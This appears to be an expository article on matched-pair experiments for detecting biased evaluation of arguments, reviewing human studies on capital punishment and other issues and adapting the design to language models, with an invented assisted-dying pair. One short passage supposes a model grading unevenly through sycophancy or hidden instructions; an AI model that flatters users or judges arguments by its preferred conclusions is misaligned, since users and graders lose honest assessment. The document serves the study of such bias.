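# Matched argument pairs for measuring biased evaluation in language models

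## What the experiment is and where it came from

A matched-pair experiment tests whether an evaluator judges arguments by the same standard regardless of their conclusions. The evaluator may be a person or a language model (a program that produces text, now used to grade essays, review papers and check reasoning). The experimenter writes two arguments of equal quality with opposite conclusions, asks the evaluator to assess each, and compares the assessments. Psychologists developed the method in experiments on students between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, largely using arguments about capital punishment. Its use on language models is recent and, so far, piecemeal.

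A *matched pair* is two arguments built to be equal in quality but to support different conclusions. An evaluator shows an *evaluative asymmetry* when it judges two arguments differently because of their conclusions rather than their quality. A gap in ratings therefore counts as an asymmetry only once the experimenter has ruled out that one argument was better, which takes most of the work in such an experiment.

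### An invented pair about assisted dying

Suppose a country legalises assisted dying, and researchers then follow 400 terminally ill patients. This study is invented, and it has two versions. In the first, the patients' fear of dying fell after the law changed, and the argument is that legalisation was morally right because a law that relieves dying people of fear does them good. In the second, the researchers, number of patients and questionnaire are the same, but fear of dying rose, and the conclusion is that legalisation was morally wrong. The pair is useful because both versions have the same weaknesses. They lack a comparison group of patients living without the law, and they base a moral verdict on a single measured outcome, so a reader who objects to either weakness in one version should object to it in the other.

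To test a language model on this pair, the experimenter first asks it, in a separate conversation, whether legalising assisted dying is right. Its answer, given before it sees either argument, is its *prior stance*. If the answer is yes, the version in which fear fell is *congenial*, meaning that the argument's conclusion agrees with the model's prior stance, and the version in which fear rose is *uncongenial*. If the model opposes legalisation, the labels swap. The conversation is separate because the model's answer would otherwise still be in its input when it read the argument, and its critique might simply follow on from that answer.

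The experimenter then gives the model each version in a fresh conversation and asks it to assess the reasoning. The experiment looks for a model that objects to the missing comparison group in the version where fear rose but not in the version where fear fell. One such pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, because models answer differently from run to run, and a finding that legalisation made patients more afraid might just be harder to believe than its opposite.

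### Opposed studies of the death penalty

Nearly everyone cites the same social psychology study as the experiment's precursor. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates two invented studies of whether capital punishment deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it does not. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it.

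The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* reconstructs the original procedure and reports a replication. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked the 48 whose answers on capital punishment were strong and consistent. Each student read a card with one study's result and rated how far it had shifted their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. The student then read a second card describing the study's method and criticisms of it, rated how well the study was conducted and how convincing it was, wrote a short explanation, and again reported any shift in view. The student then repeated these steps for the other study. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method came with which result, so that a preference for one kind of research could not be mistaken for a preference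 for one conclusion.

The replication's materials are modelled directly on the originals. In the state-comparison study that counted against deterrence, for example, researchers matched ten pairs of neighbouring states and found more murders in the death-penalty state in eight. Critics replied that another ten pairs might have shown the opposite. The researchers tried another ten and got the same result in seven.

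The table gives the mean ratings from 1979 and from the replication, in which 118 people answered the same questions online in 2014. Each cell lists the rating of the pro-deterrence study first, then the rating of the anti-deterrence study.

| Rating (−8 to 8) | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted, 1979 | 1.5 and −1.6 | −2.1 and −0.3 |
| How convincing, 1979 | 1.4 and −1.8 | −2.1 and 0.1 |
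| How well conducted, replication | 4.02 and 0.78 | −0.56 and 2.25 |
| How convincing, replication | 4.00 and −0.10 | −1.54 and 0.68 |

Supporters and opponents ranked the same studies in opposite orders. A real difference in quality could not cause that by itself, since it should move both groups' ratings in the same direction. The gap between a group's ratings of the two studies matters more than how high the ratings are. Opponents in 1979 rated both studies poorly, but they rated the one that contradicted their view lower. The gaps in the replication differ from the original ones by about half a point on average, which is close given the 35 years between the experiments and the change from Stanford students to online participants.

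Lord and colleagues also concluded, more boldly, that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart. After reading both studies, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. This claim of attitude polarisation has held up much less well than the finding about ratings, for two reasons that *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* distinguishes.

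The Stanford students in 1979 reported their own change in attitude. Later experimenters measured attitudes before and after and took the difference, and according to the appendix, no replication that did so has found polarisation. Every student in 1979 also saw both studies, so there was no comparison group. The 118 people in the replication reported polarising just as the Stanford students had (by 2.58 points among supporters and 3.06 among opponents). But they were one arm of a larger experiment that randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, and across those arms people's beliefs shifted in the direction of the evidence they saw. Among participants with moderate views, each additional pro-deterrence study raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by about as much.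 People who started at the extremes shifted in the same way, though the estimates for them were noisier.

Polarisation looks doubtful as a general effect of reading mixed evidence, though some studies have found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, call genuine polarisation "a real but infrequent outcome" and distinguish it from a neutral person forming a moderate opinion after being made to think about a topic. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, report polarisation, especially among people with the strongest prior views.

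This hardly matters for a matched-pair experiment, which needs only the finding about ratings. A person's rating of a study also need not match its effect on their beliefs, since they may call the study poor and still shift a little towards its conclusion.

In the 1979 data, opponents of the death penalty reported moving 0.4 points in its favour after reading only the result of the pro-deterrence study. After they had also read the method and the criticisms, which gave them grounds for objecting to the study, they reported moving 0.9 points against the death penalty.

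### Watching the scrutiny as well as the verdict

Lord and colleagues gave readers both the criticisms and the rebuttals, so their experiment could not show what readers do when they have to find faults themselves. It also used only one issue. Edwards and Smith (1996) fixed both problems in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, and their first experiment is the closest thing to a template for the modern design.

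They began with a model of how a reader judges an argument. The argument automatically brings some related beliefs to mind. If its conclusion conflicts with those beliefs, but not if it agrees, the reader then deliberately searches memory for material to undermine the argument, and whatever the search turns up lowers the final judgement. (They call congenial arguments "compatible" and uncongenial ones "incompatible".) From this they predicted that uncongenial arguments would get lower ratings, take longer to read, and prompt more thoughts, with a larger share of refutations.

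Low ratings of uncongenial arguments could not have identified the cause on their own, because other accounts predict them too. People on each side may just have different beliefs in memory, or, as the psychologist Ziva Kunda had proposed, they may search memory for support for their own view whichever argument they are reading. On either account, people should retrieve as much material when reading a congenial argument as when reading an uncongenial one, so measuring the quantity of thought could distinguish these accounts from the hypothesis being tested.

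In a pretest, 112 University of Michigan undergraduates gave their views on 45 statements and reported how strongly they felt and how much they knew. Edwards and Smith kept seven issues on which the students split about evenly. On all but one of these, neither side claimed to know more than the other. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students read 14 arguments in the laboratory, one for each side of each issue. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion. For example, one argument concluded that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be condemned, and its partner concluded that the penalty should be kept because an executed person is certain to commit no further crime.

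Participants were instructed to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they thought the conclusion was true. They were also reminded that agreeing with a conclusion is different from finding an argument strong. Marking an argument down because its conclusion seemed false therefore went against the instructions.

The experimenters first checked how well the arguments matched. Across the seven issues, the "pro" arguments averaged 3.53 out of 7 for strength and the "anti" arguments 3.57. Reading times were also close, at 12.35 and 11.83 seconds. The match was rougher on individual issues, as the table shows. The last column gives the correlation between participants' earlier opinions and their ratings, first for the pro argument and then for the anti argument. A positive correlation followed by a negative one indicates the bias.

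| Issue (pro position) | Mean strength, pro and anti | Correlation with prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the death penalty | 4.12 and 3.58 | .73 and −.71 |
| Require fixed minority hiring | 3.50 and 3.25 | .38 and −.63 |
| Sometimes acceptable to strike a child | 3.73 and 3.56 | .78 and −.67 |
| Parental consent for minors' abortions | 3.85 and 3.58 | .77 and −.72 |
| Allow gay and lesbian couples to adopt | 3.65 and 3.64 | .66 and −.68 |
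| Allow death sentences for murderers under 16 | 2.92 and 3.94 | .11 and −.07 |
| Allow random blood-alcohol checks | 2.94 and 3.46 | .16 and −.16 |

The people whose bias was being tested also provided the ratings used to check that the arguments in each pair were matched. This is tolerable with human participants because Edwards and Smith chose issues with about as many supporters as opponents, so the two groups' biases roughly cancel in the average. A single language model that takes the same side on every run has no opposing group to cancel its bias, so its own ratings can't show that a pair is fair.

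For the main comparisons, the experimenters included only people with a fairly firm view on the issue (1, 2, 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale). On five of the seven issues, these participants rated the argument against their view significantly weaker, at roughly half the strength of the argument for it. This is a very large effect for people explicitly told to set aside their opinion of the conclusion. They spent longer reading the argument against their view on all seven issues, and significantly longer on the same five.

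After the ratings, participants did a thought-listing task. They saw one conclusion from each issue, without its premise, and had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind. They listed 3.87 thoughts on average. Conclusions they disagreed with drew significantly more thoughts than conclusions they agreed with on three issues (the death penalty, striking a child and parental consent). The difference fell just short of significance on minority hiring and was weaker, but in the same direction, on adoption. Two judges who did not know the participants' opinions then sorted the thoughts into supporting and refuting ones, and agreed almost perfectly. On all five issues, people who disagreed with a conclusion produced significantly more refutations than people who agreed with it. Refutations outnumbered supporting thoughts by about two to one on three issues and by more than three to one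 on the other two.

Some of this abundance was repetition. One participant defending adoption by gay couples wrote that they can provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they can provide as much monitoring and money. Edwards and Smith counted such restatements separately and found more of them in response to conclusions that participants disagreed with on three issues, though the evidence from this experiment is thin (p = .06 and .07). Counting distinct objections separately from restatements is still worthwhile, especially for language models, which can be very wordy.

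Two of the seven issues, death sentences for murderers under 16 and random blood-alcohol checks, showed no bias in ratings, reading times or refutations. Edwards and Smith suggest that the students knew and cared less about these issues, but their own pretest supports this only weakly. Self-reported knowledge averaged 2.48 out of 4 on both, but it was 2.50 on adoption, where the bias was strong. Feeling about blood-alcohol checks averaged 2.92, the same as for the death penalty, where the bias was also strong. Perhaps the bias disappears only when knowledge and feeling are both low. An experimenter who had used only these two issues would have concluded that people judge arguments fairly.

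Edwards and Smith's second experiment separated strong feeling from extreme opinion. They selected people with middling scores on a factual test about the death penalty from 212 Brown University undergraduates, and 85 of those selected evaluated one argument against the penalty. Supporters of the death penalty rated the argument much weaker than opponents did. They listed an average of 5.21 thoughts, against 3.45 for opponents, and 4.02 refutations, against 1.11. Supporters with strong feelings produced more refutations than equally firm supporters with weaker feelings, and repeated themselves more. They may also have rated the argument more harshly, but the interaction between feeling and agreement only approached significance. Because the experiment used a single argument, it has no matched pair, and supporters of the death penalty might conceivably judge every argument harshly. Edwards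 and Smith checked this in the data from their first experiment and found no general difference in harshness between supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

They did not regard all of this as irrational. It can be sensible to look harder for a mistake in an argument whose conclusion seems improbable, and the claim that unequal scrutiny is an error needs a separate argument.

### What carries over to language models

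Most of these human measures have a counterpart in what a language model writes, though some fit loosely.

| Measure in people | What to record from a model | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey weeks earlier | Prior stance, from a separate conversation | The stance may change with the wording of the question |
| Strength rating from 1 to 7 | The same rating, over many runs | Some models decline to give a number |
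| Reading time | Length of the reasoning or critique before the verdict | Length also reflects habits of style |
| Number of thoughts listed | Number of distinct objections | People responded to the conclusion alone, a model to the whole argument |
| Share of refutations | Share of the critique that attacks the argument | A request for criticism pushes the share up for both arguments |
| Strength of feeling | No clear counterpart | A model that gives the same answer every time is consistent, which is a different thing |

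Reading time translates least directly from people to language models. A conventional language model does about the same amount of computation on any two texts of equal length, so it has no equivalent of a person spending longer on one of them. However, the amount it writes before reaching a verdict can vary.

A model experiment can also add a *planted flaw*, a known defect that the experimenter puts into an argument, which the human experiments lack. When a supporter of the death penalty listed four refutations, nobody could say whether they were good ones, because the arguments contained no mistake that everyone agreed was there. Longer criticism might mean that the person detected more real flaws or was just finding fault. With a planted flaw, the experimenter can check whether the critique identifies it. In the assisted-dying pair, both versions could wrongly claim that the study proves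 the law caused the change in fear, and the experimenter could count how often the model catches this mistake in each.

A complete version of the design would therefore use matched pairs with planted flaws and measure whether the model detects the flaws, how it critiques the arguments, and how strong an argument must be for the model to accept it. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv, up to October 2026, found no study that has done all of this with language models. This is limited evidence that none exists, because the searches didn't cover journals or the wider web, included no query on fallacy detection by stance or stance bias in argument ratings, and involved only a quick screening of most results.

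Parts of the design exist in other papers. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes ARGUS, a system built on language models that checks whether policy studies can support their causal claims. One of its four tests plants eleven flaws in a clean text and counts both detections and false alarms, but none of the four compares opposite conclusions. ARGUS was also systematically too severe when checked against reference labels, but severity that applies equally to both arguments in a pair is not an evaluative asymmetry. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) gives models arguments for and against political positions and measures how far their stance shifts, which is closer to studying polarisation than scrutiny.

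The most closely related study is *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), which reran four political experiments on ten models, mostly small ones. The original experiments encouraged people either to follow their party's line or to be accurate, and two also asked them to rate arguments on both sides. The models did not reproduce the human pattern. In the study about oil drilling and an immigration bill, most of the models that gave enough answers produced relative ratings of the two sides' arguments that correlated moderately with people's. In the study about tax cuts and an education bill, the correlations were weak, and none was significant.

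Pate and colleagues tested whether motivational cues in the prompt affect a model the way they affect people. They did not ask each model for its own stance and sort the arguments by whether they agreed with it, nor did they plant flaws in the arguments or analyse the models' written reasoning. Their result is therefore not evidence that models judge arguments evenly, because a model could ignore every cue about party loyalty and still be less critical of arguments whose conclusions it favours.

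Only three of their ten models answered often enough to stay in the analysis of all four studies, and whether a model answered depended partly on what the prompt contained. This incidental finding may be their most useful one for anyone planning a matched-pair experiment. If a model more often declines to rate the argument against assisted dying than the argument for it, the remaining ratings are no longer a fair sample of how it treats the pair.

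## When unequal scrutiny is an error

A model that objects to the missing comparison group only when fear of dying rose has treated the assisted-dying pair unequally. An observer might conclude that the model wanted legalisation to come out well. That conclusion rests on several steps:

1. The model judged the two arguments differently, by more than its answers vary from run to run.
2. The two arguments were equal in quality.
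3. So the difference in judgement is due to the conclusions.
4. A reader who cares only about accuracy judges equally good arguments equally, whatever they conclude.
5. So the model made an error.
6. An error that favours the model's prior stance comes from a motive to reach that conclusion.
7. So the model reasons with a motive.

Repeated runs can show that the difference is real, and careful construction can make the arguments equal. Together, these establish an evaluative asymmetry on one pair, but a general bias needs more evidence. Hahn and Harris (2014) define a bias as a systematic deviation from accuracy, so it has to appear across a range of cases. In their example, people rate themselves above their peers at easy tasks but below them at difficult ones. An experimenter who tested only assisted dying could mistake a quirk of that topic for a general leaning.

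The argument is weakest in its assumptions about what an accurate reader would do and where errors come from.

### Why an accurate reader may rate the pair unequally

Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a claim H, for instance that legalising assisted dying reduces patients' fear of dying. An unfamiliar source reports whether H is true, and the reader gives the source an even chance of being reliable. A reliable source is right 90% of the time. An unreliable one guesses, so it reports H half the time whether or not H is true. The reader updates by Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by its prior probability times the probability of the source's report if that possibility were true.

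1. A reliable source reports H if H is true and the source is right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if H is false and the source is wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The total is 0.82.
2. An unreliable source reports H with probability 0.50.
3. Both kinds of source were equally likely beforehand, so after a report of H the source is reliable with probability 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50) = 0.62.
4. A reliable source reports not-H with probability 0.18, and an unreliable one with probability 0.50. After a report of not-H, the source is therefore reliable with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) = 0.26.

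The reader makes no mistake in rating the source very differently depending on its conclusion, which is all the reader knows about it. A reader who is only 10% sure of H gets the same two numbers, reversed. Together, these readers reproduce the crossed ratings that Lord and colleagues found among supporters and opponents of the death penalty, although neither reader wants H to be true or false.

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) found that advanced graduate students and practising scientists also judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs. Among the students, the size of the effect depended on how strong those beliefs were. It would also depend on belief strength for a Bayesian reader, since someone who is 50% sure of H rates both sources at 0.50.

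An accurate reader in this example may call the unwelcome source probably unreliable but must still give its report as much weight as a welcome one. Averaged over both kinds of source, a report of not-H has probability 0.3 if H is true and 0.7 if H is false. It therefore multiplies the odds on H by 3/7, from 9 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1, and the reader's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.79. A report of H multiplies the odds by 7/3, the same factor in the opposite direction, and raises confidence to 0.95. These multipliers are the same for every reader, however sure of H they were. Staying at 0.90 because the source is probably unreliable would be an error, since the fall to 0.79 already allows for the chance that it was guessing.

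An experimenter could therefore ask a model for its probability of H before and after each report and compare the shifts in odds. Unequal shifts are harder to justify than unequal ratings, but they could still be legitimate if the model had evidence that unreliable sources tend to favor one side. The test is also only as reliable as the model's stated probabilities.

Hahn and Harris use idealised Bayesian agents to check whether an experiment can detect bias. In one study they examine, experimenters told some participants the chance of getting cancer and gave others the same figure as the chance of not getting it. Participants rated their own chance of the bad outcome lower than that of the good outcome, which looked like optimism. But only about 40% of people get cancer in their lifetime, so more people have knowledge pointing to a low risk than to a high one, and accurate agents would produce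 the same result. A matched-pair experiment should also pass this check. It fails if it asks how well a study was conducted, because unbiased agents could also rate the two studies differently.

Hahn and Harris conclude that most research on motivated reasoning has not done enough to establish bias, though they do not claim that people are fully rational. Most of the experiments show only that responses differ between conditions. A Bayesian reader's responses would also differ, so a convincing test has to predict how large the difference should be. In the example above, the reader's beliefs warrant ratings of 0.62 and 0.26, and the gap between ratings of 0.90 and 0.10 would be too large.

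### Questions that the text can settle

The Bayesian objection works because the text leaves the reader unsure whether the source is reliable. It is much weaker when the text contains everything needed for the answer.

Unequal scrutiny is most clearly an error when judging whether an argument is deductively valid. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose one person argues that every act that shortens a life is wrong, that assisted dying shortens a life, and that assisted dying is therefore wrong. Another argues that every act that relieves suffering is permissible, that assisted dying relieves suffering, and that assisted dying is therefore permissible. Both arguments are valid. A reader who rejects either conclusion has to reject a premise, and it is a mistake to call the argument invalid, however confident the reader is that its conclusion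 is false.

Edwards and Smith told participants to judge how well a conclusion followed from its premise, not whether the conclusion was true. This only partly avoids the objection when arguments are not deductive. For example, the risk of condemning innocent people is a stronger reason to abolish the death penalty if courts convict innocent people more often. If the premise doesn't say how often this happens, readers rely on what they already believe. Stating the figure in the premise leaves less room for those beliefs to affect their judgment.

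Matched pairs are more promising for testing whether a model finds a defect that is visible in the text. If neither version of the description of the 400 patients includes a comparison group, a model that identifies this defect in only one version has missed it in the other. But someone who expects fear to rise as death approaches, whatever the law says, will reasonably worry more about the missing group in the version where fear rose, because the illness alone could explain the result. An experimenter should therefore score whether the model finds the defect separately from how serious it rates the defect.

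Even a clear error on such a task is not yet evidence of a motive. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) discusses an experiment in which people who could correctly interpret figures about a skin cream did worse when identical figures challenged their views on gun control. The figures settled the answer, so these people were wrong. But Williams notes that the cause could be belief bias, which is difficulty evaluating arguments whose conclusions one disbelieves. Belief bias also occurs with conclusions that hardly anyone cares about, such as "Mice are insects".

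### Looking harder where mistakes are likelier

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports the argument that it is rational to look harder at uncongenial arguments, because someone whose outlook rests on experience and reasons should expect those arguments to contain more flaws. Suppose a reader expects flaws in 30% of uncongenial arguments and 10% of congenial ones, and a close check catches 80% of flaws. The chance of finding a flaw is then 24% for an uncongenial argument and 8% for a congenial one, so a reader with time for only one close check should check the uncongenial argument.

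This policy can easily appear to confirm itself. Suppose 20% of the arguments on each side are flawed, and the reader catches 80% of flaws by reading closely but only 20% by skimming. Out of 100 arguments on each side, the reader finds 16 flawed ones among the uncongenial arguments, which they read closely, and 4 among the congenial ones, which they skim. Unless the reader allows for this difference in scrutiny, the uncongenial side will seem to make four times as many mistakes.

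Hutmacher and colleagues add that the defence depends on how the reader acquired the outlook. If people form their outlook by choosing which sources to trust, it is a poor guide to where the flaws are. They contrast the Bayesian standard with one that requires a reader to judge a study's method the same way whether or not the result is welcome. Experiments can show which standard people follow but not which they should follow.

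Limited attention is easier to test as a defence of unequal scrutiny in language models than in people. The experimenter can give each argument its own conversation and tell the model to check every step. If the gap in detection then disappears, the model was probably putting less effort into one of the arguments. If the gap remains, limited attention is a weak justification for it. Some uses of models also require equal scrutiny, even if unequal scrutiny would be the best policy for a private reader. For example, a model that grades essays should check a student's reasoning equally closely whether or not it doubts the conclusion.

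### Believing a conclusion and wanting it

When a model makes a real error, the cause may be a prior belief that the uncongenial conclusion was false, or something like a motive to reject it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard experiments often cannot support conclusions about motive. In one common design, the experimenter describes identical methods and changes only whether the result is politically welcome. Williams explains that this also changes whether the result fits what the participant already believes.

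Collecting more data with the same design doesn't separate the effects of belief and motive. Williams cites a meta-analysis of 51 such experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, which found partisan bias among both Democrats and Republicans in the United States, but its results have the same problem. The psychologist Keith Stanovich replied that the prior beliefs may themselves be products of motivated reasoning. Williams agrees that they may be, but answers that the experiments can't show this because they don't test where the beliefs came from. He does think that partisans engage in motivated reasoning, but he bases this on a broader theory, in which loyalty to a party makes people act like its press secretaries.

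Some experiments try to separate the effects of people's beliefs from those of their preferences. Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* proposes a design for distinguishing political motives from truth-seeking Bayesian reasoning. In a 2024 study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Celniker and Ditto asked participants whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the method of an invented study, some knowing its results and some not. Both beliefs and preferences contributed to biased judgements. This result is better evidence of a motive than a simple difference in ratings, although people may believe that a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works.

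With the assisted-dying pair, the experimenter can likewise separate belief from preference by asking a model how likely legalisation is to reduce fear of dying and, in another conversation, whether legalisation is right. A model that favours legalisation but expects it to increase fear would be especially informative, because its belief and preference predict opposite asymmetries in its scrutiny of the two arguments.

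*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) presents another challenge to the purely Bayesian account, whose defenders usually explain why people are sceptical of unwelcome information. In four studies, Jettinghoff found that people also treat weak information, such as an anecdote or the opinion of a single non-expert, as evidence when it supports a conclusion they prefer.

This is weaker evidence against the Bayesian account than it first seems, because the Bayesian reader in the worked example also raised the chance that an agreeable source was reliable, from 0.50 to 0.62. But that is a judgement about the source's accuracy, and whether an anecdote can count as evidence at all should not depend on which side it helps. In two further experiments, Jettinghoff gave participants a moral motive. Even those who said that evidence alone should guide belief selectively counted anecdotes as evidence,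 which is harder to explain without a motive.

### Moral reasons for unequal standards

Some people would admit to using unequal standards and defend them. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) asked 122 adults in one study and 225 in another about propositions such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. People were more likely to hold a belief if it seemed morally good to them, even after accounting for how much evidence they thought they had. In three further studies, people recognised that moral considerations had influenced their reasoning and still approved of it.

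Jettinghoff likewise found that many people approve of letting moral goals guide their factual beliefs. Those who approved of social and emotional influences on belief showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved did not. Approval does not make the practice right, and Cusimano and Lombrozo take no position on whether people should reason this way.

It can be consistent to demand much stronger evidence for one conclusion than for its opposite when wrongly relying on that conclusion would do more harm. Suppose a committee must decide whether to rely on the claim that legal safeguards protect vulnerable patients from pressure to die, and wrongly relying on it would be four times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it. If the claim is true with probability *p*, the expected harm is 4 × (1 − *p*) from relying on it and *p* from rejecting it. Relying on it is better only when *p* is above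 0.8, so the committee should act on the opposite claim, that the safeguards fail, once that claim is more than 20% likely.

Cusimano and Lombrozo would still call this a bias, because they use the term for any influence on belief from considerations unrelated to accuracy. The defence also supports only a higher bar for acting on the claim, and *p* itself should still come from an even-handed reading of the arguments. Otherwise the committee applies its caution twice, once when it reads the evidence and again when it sets the bar. The stakes also don't justify noticing a missing comparison group in one study and overlooking it in the other. An experimenter who wants to exclude this defence can ask the model to find flaws rather than ask which policy it would adopt.

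### What a motive could be in a language model

Ziva Kunda, whom Hutmacher and colleagues quote, traced motivated reasoning to "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". Whether a language model has wishes is disputed, but we need not settle this to run an experiment. We can define a motive as anything, other than evidence about the question, that pushes the model's evaluation towards one conclusion.

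Several things could play this role. A prompt may assign the model a persona with political loyalties. The model may be sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with whatever the user seems to think. Its developer may have given it instructions that users can't see, or its training may have rewarded some conclusions more than others.

A good test changes one of these while leaving the model's beliefs alone. For example, an experimenter could tell the model that it works for a group campaigning to legalise assisted dying. Suppose the model still gives the same probability that legalisation reduces fear, but stops mentioning the missing comparison group in the version where fear fell. The instruction would have changed the evaluation without changing the stated belief, which is reasonable evidence of a motive in this limited sense. A preference acquired in training is harder to isolate because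 no prompt reliably removes it. The method also suits factual premises better than purely moral conclusions, because it is hard to separate believing that legalisation is right from favouring it.

### Four human studies repeated on ten models

Pate and colleagues come closest to varying motives in this way. The four human studies had 73 conditions in all, and Pate and colleagues planned 3,574 runs per model, with at least 44 in each condition. They gave the models no personas in the main experiment. Where the human results were split by party, they compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left.

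They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare each model with people. Tau is 1 if the model and the people rank the conditions identically by support for a policy (or by change in support), −1 if the rankings are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Topic | Cues that varied | Effect on people | Correlation between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy law | Expecting to justify one's party loyalty or one's opinion; party endorsements | The party cue moved opinions towards the party line | −0.03 to 0.53 (7 models, 2 significant) |
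| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicised science; warnings and corrections | Politicised science lowered support; warnings and corrections raised it | −0.02 to 0.50 (4 models, none significant) |
| Oil drilling and an immigration bill | How sharply the parties disagreed | Sharp disagreement moved opinions towards the party line | −0.26 to 0.31 (4 models, 1 significant) |
| Tax cuts and an education bill | Party disagreement, endorsements and personal importance | All three affected support or argument ratings | −0.02 to 0.22 (7 models, none significant) |

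The resemblance is weak, though not every study could have detected a moderate one. The fracking and nanotube study had only 12 conditions, so even a correlation of 0.50 was not significant.

Pate and colleagues also dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. In the opinion analyses, this removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study, including all four for Claude 4.5 Haiku. When they asked five of the models to give reasons before the number, far fewer answers were missing, but the correlations with people stayed low. Giving models demographic personas in the fracking and nanotube study did not produce the human pattern either. Several of the models were old by 2026, and larger current models might behave differently.

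A model can correlate weakly with people and still evaluate the two sides unequally, partly because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the conditions. If a model adds two points to its rating of every argument for a conclusion it favours, regardless of the cues, the gap between its ratings of the two sides grows by the same amount in every condition. This leaves the order of the conditions, and therefore the correlation, unchanged, so the measure would not detect the bias even if it were severe.

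Equal ratings do not necessarily show that a model is fair, either. A model that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one may rate a matched pair equally because it rates most arguments alike. In the drilling and immigration study, the original researchers had written strong and weak arguments for each side. On the immigration bill, only Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the two sides in line with the intended strengths. On oil drilling, only o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small did so, and only in part.

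## Building arguments of equal quality for opposite conclusions

A matched pair is only useful if its two arguments really are equally good, and "equally good" can mean several things:

- The arguments have the same logical form.
- The premises, if true, support the two conclusions equally strongly.
- The premises are equally credible.
- A panel with as many supporters as opponents gives the arguments equal ratings.

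A pair can meet some of these standards and fail others. Of the two valid arguments about assisted dying, one starts from the principle that every act that shortens a life is wrong, and the other from the principle that every act that relieves suffering is permissible. The arguments have the same form, and their premises support their conclusions equally. But the first principle would also condemn killing in self-defence, and the second would permit robbing a stranger to buy someone painkillers. A reader who finds one of these results harder to accept will find the argument whose principle implies it weaker, without making a logical mistake.

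A panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents doesn't show whether two arguments are equally good either, because their biases cancel only if both sides are equally partisan. Suppose supporters of assisted dying rate the argument for it 5 out of 7 and the argument against it 4, while opponents rate them 2 and 6. The averages are 3.5 for the first argument and 5 for the second, which fit two explanations. The arguments may be equally good, with supporters favouring their own side by 1 point and opponents favouring theirs by 4. Or the argument against may be better by 1.5 points, with each side favouring its own by 2.5.

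Argument quality may not be a single quantity that can be equalised. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as having several dimensions, and *ArgBench* (2026), a set of tests of how well models handle arguments, notes that it often depends on the audience. The experimenter therefore has to choose the kind of equality that the measurement needs. If the model is judging whether a conclusion follows, the premises of both arguments must support their conclusions equally, but the credibility of those premises should not matter. If the model is rating how convincing each argument is overall, credibility matters too. The safest approach is to write the arguments with equal form and equal support, and to check credibility with ratings.

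### Three ways to write a pair

One way to build a matched pair is to keep a study's method and reverse its result, as in the assisted-dying pair and the capital punishment studies of Lord, Ross and Lepper. This approach works well because every sentence about the method is the same in both versions, so any visible defect in one is also in the other. When it fails, it is typically because the result can affect how much a defect matters. The missing comparison group, for example, is a more serious worry when fear rose. The approach also only produces arguments that rest on a factual finding, so the experimenter still has to add a moral principle to get from the finding to a verdict.

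Another way is to write a separate premise for each side, such as wrongful convictions against the death penalty and reoffending for it. Edwards and Smith did this, aiming for moderately strong arguments that a reader could refute without simply disagreeing with what the conclusion implied. This requirement is sensible, because an argument that nobody can fault can't reveal differences in scrutiny. Separate premises let the experimenter use the considerations that people actually raise, including purely moral ones. But the method doesn't ensure that the two considerations carry equal weight, and the arguments about death sentences for murderers under 16 differed by a full point on a seven-point scale.

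An experimenter can also take ready-made arguments from a debate website, though this introduces further differences between the arguments. To test whether readers notice that a text is one-sided, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (*Differential Bias*, 2022) assembled short texts from a collection of 12,000 arguments on 465 topics. They used only arguments of two or three sentences, and within a topic only arguments about the same aspect. They also screened out hostile language and shuffled the order for each reader. Without the restriction to one aspect, the argument for abortion might be about a woman's body and the argument against it about international law, and a reader may simply care more about one of these subjects. Palomino and colleagues could not control how openly each argument revealed its side, or every difference in word choice.

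The remaining method is to fill one template with opposed content. Here is a template that argues from an accepted case to a disputed one:

- A doctor may switch off a ventilator when the patient asks. Prescribing a lethal drug to a dying patient who asks is no different in any way that matters. So a doctor may prescribe it.
- A doctor may not prescribe a lethal drug to a healthy person who asks. Prescribing a lethal drug to a dying patient who asks is no different in any way that matters. So a doctor may not prescribe it.

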